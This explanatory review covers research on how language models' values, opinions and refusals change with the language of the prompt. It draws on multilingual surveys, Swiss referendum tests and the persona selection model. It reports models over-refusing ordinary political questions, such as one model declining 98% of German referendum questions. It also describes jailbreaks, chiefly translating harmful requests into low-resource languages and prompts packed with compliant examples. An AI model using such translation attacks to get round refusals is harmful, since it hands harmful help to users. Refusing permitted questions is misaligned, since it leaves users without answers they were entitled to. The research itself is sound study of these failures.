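# How language models' values and safety behaviour vary with the language of the prompt

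## What could make a model's values and refusals depend on language?

A language model's answer can change with the language of the question. A commercial assistant that normally refuses a harmful request in English may comply if the user translates it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, notes that this happens especially in languages with less training text. The opinions a model expresses may also shift. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026), Labat, Ollion and Yvon illustrate this possibility with a model that agrees with the survey item "work is a duty towards society" in English but disagrees with it in German. They call a model that answers alike in every language a polyglot, and one whose answers depend on the language a multitude.

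The prompt language is the language the user writes in. It is separate from any country or identity the request mentions; for example, a user can ask about Egyptian law in English. Cross-lingual consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answer is right.

In this field, a model's "values" are regularities in its answers and advice. A model values protecting the environment over economic growth, for example, if it ranks it higher under most phrasings of the question and its advice leans the same way. The term doesn't imply that the model has an inner life. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) think it is inappropriate to attribute beliefs, preferences or goals to a dialogue system, although they allow that a character the system plays can appear to have them. Researchers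 can measure the regularities without settling that dispute.

### From web text to an assistant that refuses

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, where English has by far the largest share, though slightly less than half. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) lists the language shares of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 2021: 46.3% English, 6.0% Russian, 5.4% German and 5.3% Chinese, with French, Japanese and Spanish at a little over 4% each. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports a similar share for English, which was the content language of 49.5% of websites in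 mid-August 2026, followed by Spanish with 6.0%.

Researchers sort languages into bands by such shares. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, use a common scheme in which a high-resource language has more than 1% of Common Crawl pages, a medium-resource language between 0.1% and 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. Of the 30 languages they compared with English, 11 were high-resource, 10 medium and 9 low. These cut-offs are conventions, and *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), which also draws the line at 0.1% of online content, notes that no universal definition exists. To account for the number of speakers, it also divides a language's share of websites by its native speakers' share of the world's population. English scores 10.59 on that ratio and Spanish only 0.96, though both are clearly high-resource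 languages.

All of these figures are proxies for the amount of text in each language that a given model learned from, which outside researchers usually cannot see. They can be misleading for a particular model. For example, Yoo and colleagues point out that Qwen3, a model from a Chinese laboratory, probably had a larger share of Chinese in its training text than Common Crawl would suggest.

After pretraining, a network is called a base model and only continues text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. This produces an assistant persona, the helpful AI character that the model presents by default.

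Refusal is one of the behaviours that models learn in post-training. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the compliance rate is the share that it answers. Some studies also count deflections, which are irrelevant or incoherent replies that neither help nor refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it learned to withhold. Simply translating a harmful request into some languages is enough to jailbreak a model.

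### Five explanations

On the single-character account, the assistant is the same in every language but has been trained more thoroughly in some than in others. A model that has seen refusals mostly in English would refuse less reliably in other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested part of this directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built a set of refusal examples in 12 European languages and trained models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training in English alone was not enough to make the models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge.

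This result is what we would expect from uneven training, since the model had lacked examples in the other languages. It is weaker evidence that the model has a single character across languages, because multilingual training would also help if the model had a separate character in each language and each had to be trained separately.

The several-characters account, in which the prompt's language selects the character a model plays, draws on a broader view of language models. Shanahan and colleagues describe a dialogue system as playing a role. Its training text includes novels, interviews, biographies and news articles, so the base model can continue a text in the manner of a great many characters. An introductory prompt, which the user does not see, sets out the part to play, and the user's messages then extend or overwrite it. The model maintains a distribution over the characters that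 fit the conversation so far, instead of committing to one in advance, and each new line narrows that distribution.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a model produces each answer as it goes. If the player asks it to regenerate the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. They conclude that a jailbreak does not expose a hidden self, because there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the base model. Their discussion focuses on base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse requests.

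The prompt language is part of the conversation so far, and different populations write in Japanese and Portuguese. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) explicitly lists the target language as a feature of a simulated character, along with personal background and writing style.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to finished assistants. They write for Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and they claim no originality for the core idea. The formal statement of *the persona selection model* resembles Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas, and implicit in that distribution are various hypotheses about the assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.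 Each post-training example pairs an input *x* with an output *y*. Hypotheses on which the assistant would reply *y* to *x* gain weight, and hypotheses that predict the opposite lose it. One can write the rule for a hypothesis *h* as

P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *h*) × P(*h*).

Post-training leaves the model with a distribution over possible assistant personas, and a user's prompt can shift the probabilities again. Marks and colleagues explain one kind of jailbreak this way. A prompt full of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies, so the model complies too.

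Some of their evidence bears on language indirectly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states. Learning a surface feature of the text had led the model to imitate a whole type of speaker. Language is also a surface feature, and it correlates with where writers live and what they believe. In another experiment, a model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German without having seen any demonstration. Models can evidently link a character to a language, but the several-characters account requires a language to elicit a character, which neither experiment tested.

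Yoo and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a different version of the assistant for each language if assistant figures and descriptions of AI systems in the pretraining text differ between languages. They also suggest that unequal amounts of conversational training may then add to the difference. They could not check this because they did not have access to the training data.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that language selects a character. They also do not assert that the assistant is one coherent persona across contexts, and their model leaves open how far any particular cue will shift the distribution over personas. A change of language may change which one appears if post-training has left several likely personas, but it will hardly matter if nearly all of the weight is on one. Persona selection is therefore a reason to take the several-characters account seriously, but it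 is not evidence that the account is correct.

The persona account can also allow for uneven training. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author who may be unable to write a character well, even though the character is the same. They also discuss the possibility that post-training adds something like a content filter, separate from any persona. If refusals work that way, a missing refusal in Zulu shows a gap in the filter but doesn't show which character is answering.

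A commenter on *the persona selection model* criticised this flexibility, objecting that its defenders could have told an equally plausible story if most of the evidence had come out the other way, and that surprising forward predictions would be much more valuable. A co-author replied that a failed bird-name experiment could not have been presented as support, and that results of this kind had changed many observers' minds, including his own. The objection is strong in the case of language, because an account that treats every difference between Thai and English as another character could explain any result. Such an account needs to predict particular kinds of difference in advance.

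**The assistant may have one character that adapts to the user.** A message in Korean is good evidence that the user lives in Korea or grew up there, and a sensible adviser would take that into account when answering questions about tipping, tenancy law or how to address a father-in-law. On this explanation, the assistant has the same aims in every language but makes different assumptions about the user, so some of the variation would be desirable. This accounts for differences in advice better than differences in refusals, since a user's nationality is no reason to help with a poison that the assistant would otherwise refuse to help with.

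**Failure to understand the language.** A model with little training in a language may misread a request, or recognise its topic but miss the harm in it. Misreading surely explains some odd replies, especially deflections. It explains compliance less well, because a model that answers a translated request with specific, usable instructions has evidently understood most of it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests this explanation by comparing refusals of harmful and harmless requests, since a general loss of ability to follow instructions should affect both. Models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while continuing to answer harmless ones, and a signal distinguishing the two was still present inside the models. Understanding is a matter of degree, though, and a model might detect that a request is harmful, but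 too weakly to refuse it.

**Measurement error.** Measured differences between languages may also come from the test itself. Translators can make a question milder or blunter. An automated judge, usually another language model, may grade replies less accurately in Amharic than in English. Question wording and answer format can affect results even within one language. Labat and colleagues cite earlier findings that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can sharply reduce performance, that models give logically inconsistent answers to paraphrased or negated statements, and that the option a model rates most probable sometimes differs from its free-text answer.

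Their own design shows how much work it takes to rule out such effects. They used professional survey questions that human translators had already put into eight languages. Each question had five possible answers, and they tested all 120 orderings of those answers, with letters or numbers as labels and three different endings to the prompt. This gave 720 versions of each question in each language, or 5,760 across all eight, which lets a researcher compare the difference between languages with the variation within each one. Few studies are this thorough. Yoo and colleagues, for example, used a language model for their translations and had no human check them.

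### The comparison with bilingual people

People also answer differently in different languages. In what psychologists call cultural frame switching, described by Hong and colleagues in 2000, a cue in the surroundings activates one of a bicultural person's two sets of cultural knowledge. *Cultural Switching*, a teaching text from Maricopa Community Colleges, reports that Chinese Americans explained behaviour more by people's inner traits after seeing American icons such as Superman. The language in use can also be a cue, according to the same text. Mexican Americans have expressed their personalities differently depending on the language they used.

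People's moral choices can also change with language, for a reason unrelated to culture. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked 725 native speakers of Spanish or English whether they would push a man off a footbridge, killing him, to save five others from a runaway trolley. Of those asked in their native language, 18% said yes, compared with 44% of those asked in a foreign language. The shift was in the same direction for Spanish speakers reading in English and English speakers reading in Spanish, so the norms of either culture could not be the cause. It was 32 percentage points among less proficient speakers and 20 among more proficient ones. Later research found a smaller effect and disputed its mechanism. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, replicated the effect for the footbridge case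 but attributed it to reduced access to social and moral norms, whereas Costa and colleagues had attributed it to weaker emotion. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* cites a meta-analysis that found a significant effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and even there the effect was very small.

Variation in a model's answers across languages does not establish that it has several characters, just as a Spaniard who answers differently in English is not two people. The kind of variation is more informative. Costa and colleagues' design is a good template for studying it, because they used Spanish and English each as both a native and a foreign language. This let them separate the effect of weak command of a language from the effect of the culture associated with it.

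### Telling the explanations apart

The five explanations lead to different expectations about experiments that researchers can run.

| Explanation | What the gap should follow | Pattern of values after a change of language | Same user background stated in every prompt | English persona prompt | Internal directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven training of one character | Volume of training data | Survives, in weaker or noisier form | Gap remains | Does not reproduce the gap | Shared, with a weaker signal in some languages |
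| Different characters selected by language | Culture of the people who write the language | Gives way to another coherent pattern | Most of the gap remains | Reproduces much of the gap | Differ between languages |
| One character adapting to the user | Where speakers of the language usually live | Survives, while local advice changes | Gap closes | May reproduce some of it | Shared |
| Failure to understand | The model's competence in the language | Dissolves into near-random answers | Gap remains | Does not reproduce the gap | Harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart |
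| Measurement error | The translator, answer format or judge | Changes with the format, even within one language | Gap remains | Does not reproduce the gap | Shared |

The effects of data volume and culture are hard to separate. Many low-resource languages are spoken in countries where people also answer value surveys differently from Americans and Britons, so either factor could explain a gap that widens from Spanish to Bengali. Comparing languages where the two factors don't coincide can help separate them. Japanese and Russian have plenty of text and come from societies unlike the United States. Icelandic has little text, but Iceland is socially close to the other Nordic countries, whose languages have more. If a model's Icelandic answers differ more from its English answers than its Japanese answers do, data volume is the more likely cause.

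A researcher has to compare many answers to tell whether a model keeps the same pattern of values across languages. A model might rate obedience in children a little higher in Arabic than in English and still rank it below independence in both. A single shifted answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has a different character in another language. The evidence is much stronger if many values change order, and the new order persists when the questions are rephrased and forms a coherent outlook.

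The two tests that use prompts measure different things. In one, the *user* states a background ("I live in Toronto") in every language, so the assistant no longer has to infer it, and any difference that came from inferring it should disappear. In the other, the researcher uses an English persona prompt, which instructs the *model* to answer as, for example, a native speaker of Korean or a citizen of Egypt. If Korean text makes the model adopt a Korean character, an English persona prompt for that character should produce similar answers. Labat and colleagues cite a study in which Helwe and colleagues varied both language and persona. They gave models a political questionnaire in 50 languages and also asked them to impersonate citizens of various countries.

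However, a persona prompt can fail simply if the model has learned a caricature of Koreans from English text, quite unlike the character it would learn from text that Koreans wrote. A mismatch between the two conditions is therefore only weak evidence against the several-characters account, although a match supports it.

Different explanations may also account for different parts of the evidence. Refusals might weaken in a language because safety examples are scarce, while opinions shift in the same language because its writers hold different views. A result about refusals therefore can't be assumed to apply to opinions, or vice versa.

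The remaining test is to look inside the model. As a network processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that change from token to token. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait or behaviour. One such direction separates harmful from harmless requests and controls refusal. Another, the Assistant Axis, separates the default assistant from other roles. Researchers check what a direction controls by steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model runs and watching how the output changes. If the same direction governs refusal in English and in Thai, the natural reading is that the model has a single mechanism with a weak signal in Thai. Different directions would fit the several-characters account better, but similarity between directions is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed threshold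 for how different they must be to count as evidence of separate assistants.

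## Do models answer value questions differently in different languages?

Models answer value questions differently in different languages, but the size of the difference varies widely between models and questions. Some recent models give nearly the same answers in four languages, while others change their answer to about half of the questions. Averaged over a whole questionnaire, the shifts are usually small. They are also hard to separate from the effects of the questionnaire's format, which can be larger.

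### The same survey in eight languages

Labat and colleagues tested language models on questions from the European Values Study, which asks people across Europe about work, family, the environment and other matters. They released a corpus of 142 questions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Because running every prompt variation is expensive, they tested only the 24 questions with a five-point answer scale, usually from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

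They first put ten questions to more than thirty open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They took the letter or number to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer. They measured consistency as the share of all versions of a question, across languages and formats, that produced the model's most common answer. Random answering would score 20%. Only seven models scored above 40%, and all seven had been trained to follow instructions and had at least 7 billion parameters. They then put the remaining 14 questions to these seven models.

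The most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer to 59% of the versions of a question on average. The figure rose to 77% when the researchers merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", so the model still gave a different answer in nearly a quarter of the versions. This measure doesn't separate differences between languages from inconsistency within a language. A model that answers inconsistently in every language could get the same score as one that consistently agrees in Czech and consistently disagrees in French.

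To separate the two, Labat and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the language and the response, which is how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L).

Here *R* is the model's response to a given question, *L* is the language and *H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. On the merged three-point scale, entropy is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and about 1.58 for one that gives all three answers equally often. Mutual information is 0 if the language makes no difference to how often the model gives each answer, and 1 bit if the model always agrees in four of the languages and always disagrees in the other four.

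The average effect of language was between 0.19 and 0.35 bits in each of the seven models. Dividing these figures by each model's average entropy suggests that language accounts for between a sixth and a third of the unpredictability in its answers. The order of the answer options had a similar effect, at 0.21 to 0.26 bits, which was slightly larger than the effect of language in four of the seven models. It hardly mattered whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers, or which character ended the prompt.

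Labat and colleagues rely more on a normalised version of the measure, on which language scores higher than option order in all seven models. They normalise because there are 120 orders and only eight languages, and a variable with many values can look informative by chance. However, the formula's denominator includes each variable's own entropy, which is about 7 bits for order and 3 for language, so normalising lowers the score for order much more. A cautious reading is that changing the language affects answers about as much as shuffling the options. Researchers who ask each question once per language, in a single order, could easily mistake one effect for the other.

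The averages also hide large differences between questions. Every model, in every language, most often rejected the idea that employers should favour men over women. The models also most often agreed that homosexual couples make equally good parents and that taxes should go towards preventing pollution. The only exception on each of these two questions was the smallest Qwen model, which most often gave a neutral answer in one language.

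Answers varied most on whether people need a job to develop their talents, whether children must care for ailing parents, whether work should come before spare time and whether having children is a duty to society. On the question about jobs and talents, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct mostly agreed in three languages, was neutral in four and disagreed in one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed that children must care for ailing parents in three languages and disagreed in five, while the larger Llama model agreed in all eight.

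The questions with uniform answers mostly concern discrimination or the environment. Labat and colleagues note that post-training commonly discourages harm to people and the environment, so it may have made these answers consistent across languages without doing the same for opinions about work and family. They also consider that what models learn in one language may transfer incompletely to others, and their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the result fits poorly with a simple several-characters account, in which changing the language should change the model's whole outlook. It could still fit a weaker version, in which post-training leaves several characters that share some values and differ on the rest.

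The study covers 24 questions and doesn't test paraphrases, and its seven consistent models all date from 2024. It provides strong evidence that language affects some answers in a structured way, but weaker evidence about how many value questions are affected or how current models behave.

### Swiss referendums in four languages

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested newer models on concrete decisions. For each federal referendum, the Swiss government publishes an explanatory booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler gave leading models the booklets for 48 proposals voted on between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer only yes or no. The main comparison used each booklet's short summary. Using the official texts avoided machine-translation errors, and Barmettler set sampling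 to be as repeatable as possible.

The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in every language, and how often it voted yes in each.

| Model | Same answer in all languages | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
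| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer between languages on one of the 48 proposals, Claude on three, and Mistral on half. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Barmettler found statistically significant differences between pairs of languages only for Llama and Mistral.

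Mistral's yes rate was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain because the model refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. The 82% is a share of the roughly 28 questions it answered, or about 23 yes votes. If it had voted no on all 20 questions it refused, the yes rate would have been about 48%, and if it had voted yes on all of them, about 90%. Even at the lower figure, the difference is real. Mistral voted yes to 23 proposals in Romansh and only 8 in German, so at least 15 votes must have changed.

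Barmettler excluded refusals from the consistency score, so a proposal on which Mistral refused to answer in Romansh counts as consistent if the other three answers match. Fewer answers are more likely to all match, so Mistral's 50% score probably overstates its consistency.

A model that gives the same answer to nearly every proposal will also often match across languages by chance. Grok voted no on at least 83% of proposals in every language. At the yes rates in the table, its answers in the four languages would have matched on about 61% of proposals even if they were unrelated. For GPT-5.4, which splits its votes almost evenly, the figure is about 13%. Grok's actual match rate of 83.3% is therefore much weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, while GPT-5.4's 97.9% is far above chance.

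GPT-5.4 may also be consistent because it remembers many of the referendum results from news coverage. Its German answers matched the actual result on 97.9% of proposals. A model that remembers how the Swiss voted can give the same answer in every language without having a stable view of its own. Barmettler looked for memorisation by comparing referendums held before and after each model's release, and found no significant drop in agreement with the results. But this test provides little evidence about a model as new as GPT-5.4, for which there were few or no later referendums. Barmettler rightly argues that memory can't explain why Mistral and Llama are inconsistent, but it could still explain part of the other models' consistency.

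The title and date of each vote also stayed in German in all four conditions. This would have made the vote easier to identify, and it may have made the conditions more alike than they would be for a user writing entirely in Italian.

A shift between languages may not reflect a political outlook. In Italian, Llama voted yes to 94% of the proposals. Barmettler classed 23 of the 48 proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative, so Llama must have accepted nearly all of both. This looks more like a tendency to say yes in Italian than a set of Italian values. A shortage of text does not explain it, because Italian has far more text online than Romansh, and Llama's yes rate in Romansh was close to its rate in German. The models' shifts between German and French also did not follow the known voting gap between the German-speaking and French-speaking regions.

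These results support a fairly narrow conclusion. Two leading models from early 2026 gave nearly the same answers about Swiss referendums across languages, while two others did not. The inconsistencies were specific to particular combinations of model and language.

### Small shifts in average scores

Two studies from September 2026 tested whole profiles of values, and both found modest effects of language. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action, to measure two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of social, moral and political values in many countries. One dimension runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedient to emancipative values, which favour autonomy, choice, equality and a voice for everyone. A model's score on each dimension is the share of its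 answers on the secular or emancipative side, from 0 to 1.

Eleven models answered the same scenarios in English and Russian. Eight were from Russian developers, and the others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 Max. Ten of the eleven gave more emancipative answers in Russian than in English, and seven gave more secular ones. The average size of the shift was 0.029 on the emancipative dimension and 0.036 on the secular one, and the largest shift was DeepSeek's, at 0.071.

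The statistical significance of such small shifts depends on what counts as an observation. Didenko and colleagues asked each question at least 30 times. When they treated every reply as an independent observation, 11 of 22 comparisons were significant after correction. But the models gave almost identical replies each time, so the repetitions added little information. When the researchers instead treated each scenario as one observation, no comparison was significant after correction. The shifts are larger than the noise between runs on these scenarios, but there is no firm evidence that a new set of scenarios would produce them.

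The models ranked in mostly the same order in English and Russian. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 for emancipative values and 0.79 for secular ones, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer could therefore learn a good deal from an English test about which models would score as more secular in Russian. Models with similar scores near the middle of the ranking may still change places.

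However, neither result shows that a model gives the same answers in both languages. Each dimension has 112 scenarios. A model that reversed ten answers in one direction and seven in the other would change 17 decisions but shift its score by only 3 in 112, or 0.027. A stable ranking of models also doesn't show that each model ranks its own values the same way in both languages. The ranking within a model matters most for deciding whether its character has changed, but Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether that ranking is stable.

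The study also varied the role the scenario gave the model. Averaged over all twenty models in the English test, the share of secular and emancipative answers was 0.573 when the model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged someone else's behaviour. This difference of 0.224 is several times the typical shift between English and Russian.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. The test uses 62 propositions to place a respondent on two scales from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Its scoring rule is not public, so the researchers submitted 372 sets of random answers to the test's website and worked out the rule from the resulting scores.

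For each model and political role, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other features. They calculated the model's expected position from the probabilities it gave to the four possible answers, then estimated how far each feature moved that position. Language often moved the expected position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points and was one of the most influential features of the test's design.

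This is a small distance on a 20-point scale, and small compared with the effect of telling a model which views to hold. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored −2.73 on the economic scale with no such instruction, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire.

Debevc and colleagues also found that political roles usually kept their positions relative to one another across languages. A model instructed to be a left-wing libertarian scored closer to that corner of the political compass than to the right-wing authoritarian corner, whatever the language. They infer that the models represent political positions in broadly the same way across languages, with translation and wording shifting the results slightly. This is plausible, but the stable ordering came from persona prompts, which state the political outlook explicitly. It shows that the models can follow a political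 label in many languages, but is weaker evidence about which views the default assistant expresses in each.

Debevc and colleagues found no tendency for languages with less text to show larger shifts. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move a model's position about as much as French or German did, which counts against a simple version of the uneven-training explanation.

### How refusals and answer formats change the scores

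Language can affect whether a model answers, which affects the average of the remaining answers. The most extreme case in the Swiss study was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 98% of the referendum questions in German when it saw only the short summary. Barmettler excluded it from the main comparison for this reason. In Romansh it refused 54%. When it received the full German text, with the arguments for and against, it refused only 13%. Grok, by contrast, refused more often in German and French when it received more text. Barmettler also cites Urman and Makhortykh, who found that Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

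Researchers have no neutral way to score these refusals. If they drop them, they assume that the unanswered questions resemble the answered ones, which is unlikely if a model avoids the most contentious topics. Counting refusals as "no" or as a neutral answer assigns the model an opinion it did not express. Researchers can at least show how much the scoring method matters by reporting each language's refusal rate next to its score, with the highest and lowest scores possible if the model had answered every question. In *GYROval* the problem was minor, because only about 2% of the replies in each language were unusable.

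The answer format can affect scores more than the language does. On the Political Compass Test, a model that always picked the first option in the standard order, whatever the proposition, would score about +4.36 on the social scale and appear clearly authoritarian. That is more than five times the largest typical effect of language. Debevc and colleagues cancelled this bias by reversing the order of the answers and their labels, so that a model that follows only the format scores at the centre.

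With this correction, random answers also score at the centre, so a low score can mean either moderation or confusion. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre in every role, and its individual answers pointed in the expected direction only half the time, which is the rate for random answers. A larger model that understands Persian poorly could look more moderate in Persian for the same reason.

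*GYROval* has the opposite weakness, because its main test always showed the two options in the same order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify the secular or emancipative option by its wording, that option came second. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative in both English and Russian, and its values would seem more stable across the two languages than they are. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have the details needed to work out how small an effect it could have detected.

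Models also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Meyer and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include statements worded in opposite directions, so that a person who agrees with one kind should disagree with the other. People's average scores on the two kinds had a strong negative correlation, while the models' scores had a strong positive one. Such response habits explained 81% to 90% of the variation among models, compared with 9% to 16% among people. If a model is more agreeable in one language than in another, as Llama seems to be in Italian, a questionnaire with unbalanced wording would show a change in values even if the values were the same.

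Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model writes when it has more room. Debevc and colleagues tested this in English by letting models write a reply before choosing an option. Switching on the Qwen models' reasoning mode moved their positions by 1.91 points on the economic scale and 1.54 on the social scale, compared with direct multiple choice. Positions moved less in ordinary chat, and that difference could have been due to chance. These figures are rough because only 12 prompt configurations per model matched exactly, but the shifts with reasoning on are larger than the usual effect of language. Didenko and colleagues report that Chetvergov and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and its free-text responses to situations.

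In the Swiss study, the models' apparent politics also changed with the instrument. On Smartvote, a questionnaire about policy proposals that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, the models agreed most with parties of the left. On the referendums, most of them agreed more with parties of the centre and centre-right. The switch from a four-point scale to a yes-or-no vote may explain part of the change, although Barmettler argues that it can't explain the change in direction. Since a model's apparent politics can change this much within German alone, a comparison between languages has to use the same instrument in each language, and its result may hold only for that instrument.

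### The dispute over Chinese and English

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, makes the most prominent claim of a broad cultural shift. The study tested two models, OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, on two distinctions from cultural psychology. An interdependent outlook defines people by their relationships and groups, while an independent one emphasises the individual. Holistic thinking focuses on context and relations between things, while analytic thinking focuses on an object and its properties. Both models gave more interdependent and more holistic answers in Chinese than in English.

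A coherent shift in the direction cultural psychologists would expect is equally consistent with the several-characters account and with an assistant adapting to a user who is presumably Chinese.

In October 2025, Sun and Wang challenged the finding. They tested eight models on a larger set of items and found that language had little effect. Testing more models and items is an advantage, since the original result came from two models and a limited set of questions and may not generalise. But their method also differed from the original. They wrote new items, required the models to give reasons, set the temperature to 0 so that the models would nearly always choose their most probable words, and in one task asked how an average Chinese person would answer.

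The new items may matter most. Labat and colleagues found that the same model could answer one question consistently across languages but not another, so two reasonable sets of items could produce different results. One benefit of new items is that a model is less likely to have seen them, and the expected answers, in its training text.

The effect of asking for reasons is harder to judge. An English-only test by Debevc and colleagues suggests that reasoning can change a model's answers, and that answers given after reasoning vary less with the wording of the prompt. If the same holds for the language of the prompt, asking for reasons could shrink differences between languages that appear when models answer without reasoning. But in *GYROval*, five models made the same choice with and without reasoning in 90% to 97% of cases, which suggests a limited effect, at least for choices between two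 options.

Temperature is a less likely explanation. Didenko and colleagues found no significant difference between a temperature of 0 and the developers' recommended settings for any of their eleven models. Debevc and colleagues warn that a low temperature can hide a model's uncertainty and make its answers more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. That would make an effect of language less predictable, but it wouldn't particularly explain why the effect would disappear.

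Asking a model how an average Chinese person would answer tests what it predicts about a population. A model could make the same prediction in both languages and still give different answers of its own. The instruction also names the culture, so the language of the prompt adds less information about which culture is meant. A null result on that task is therefore weak evidence against Lu, Song and Zhang, although this objection doesn't apply to the tasks without the instruction.

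Lu, Song and Zhang's result is good evidence that the two systems they tested shifted with the prompt language on the measures they used. But Sun and Wang give good reason to doubt that Chinese prompts make language models in general more interdependent and holistic. To tell whether the effect is real but fragile or the original finding was mistaken, researchers would need to test the original items under the original settings on the eight newer models, then introduce Sun and Wang's changes one at a time.

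## Do the answers move towards those of people who speak the language?

A model's answers usually change with the language of the question, but they don't reliably move closer to those of people who speak that language. Naming a country in the prompt generally does bring recent models' answers closer. The simplest version of the several-characters account predicts that the language alone would do this, because a question in Arabic should make the model take on the character of a typical Arabic speaker.

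### Measuring the distance from human answers

Researchers test this prediction with surveys that many people have already answered. Most use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has results from more than 1,000 people in each country, or Geert Hofstede's 24-question Values Survey Module, which gives scores on six dimensions such as individualism. They compare the model's answer with the share of people who chose each option.

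As an invented example, suppose a survey asks Egyptians whether having children is a duty to society, and a model is prompted once in English and once in Arabic to estimate the percentage who chose each answer.

| Answer (invented figures) | Egyptian respondents | Model asked in English | Model asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 45% | 10% | 20% |
| Agree | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Disagree | 15% | 40% | 30% |
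| Strongly disagree | 5% | 20% | 10% |

The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one column into another. It equals the sum of the gaps between the two columns' running totals. These totals are 45%, 80% and 95% for the Egyptians, and 10%, 40% and 80% for the model in English. The gaps of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.15 add up to 0.90 steps. Dividing by three, the longest possible move on a four-point scale, gives a distance of 0.30, where 0 means identical answers and 1 means opposite ends of the scale. The same calculation gives 0.17 for the Arabic answers, so switching to Arabic brought the model's answers 0.13 closer to the Egyptians'.

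Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, subtract this distance from 1 and average over all questions to get an alignment score:

A = (1/|*Q*|) Σ [1 − W(*D*ₘ, *D*ₕ) / (*N* − 1)].

Here *Q* is the set of questions, *D*ₘ and *D*ₕ are the model's and the humans' distributions of answers to a question, W is the Wasserstein distance and *N* is the number of options.

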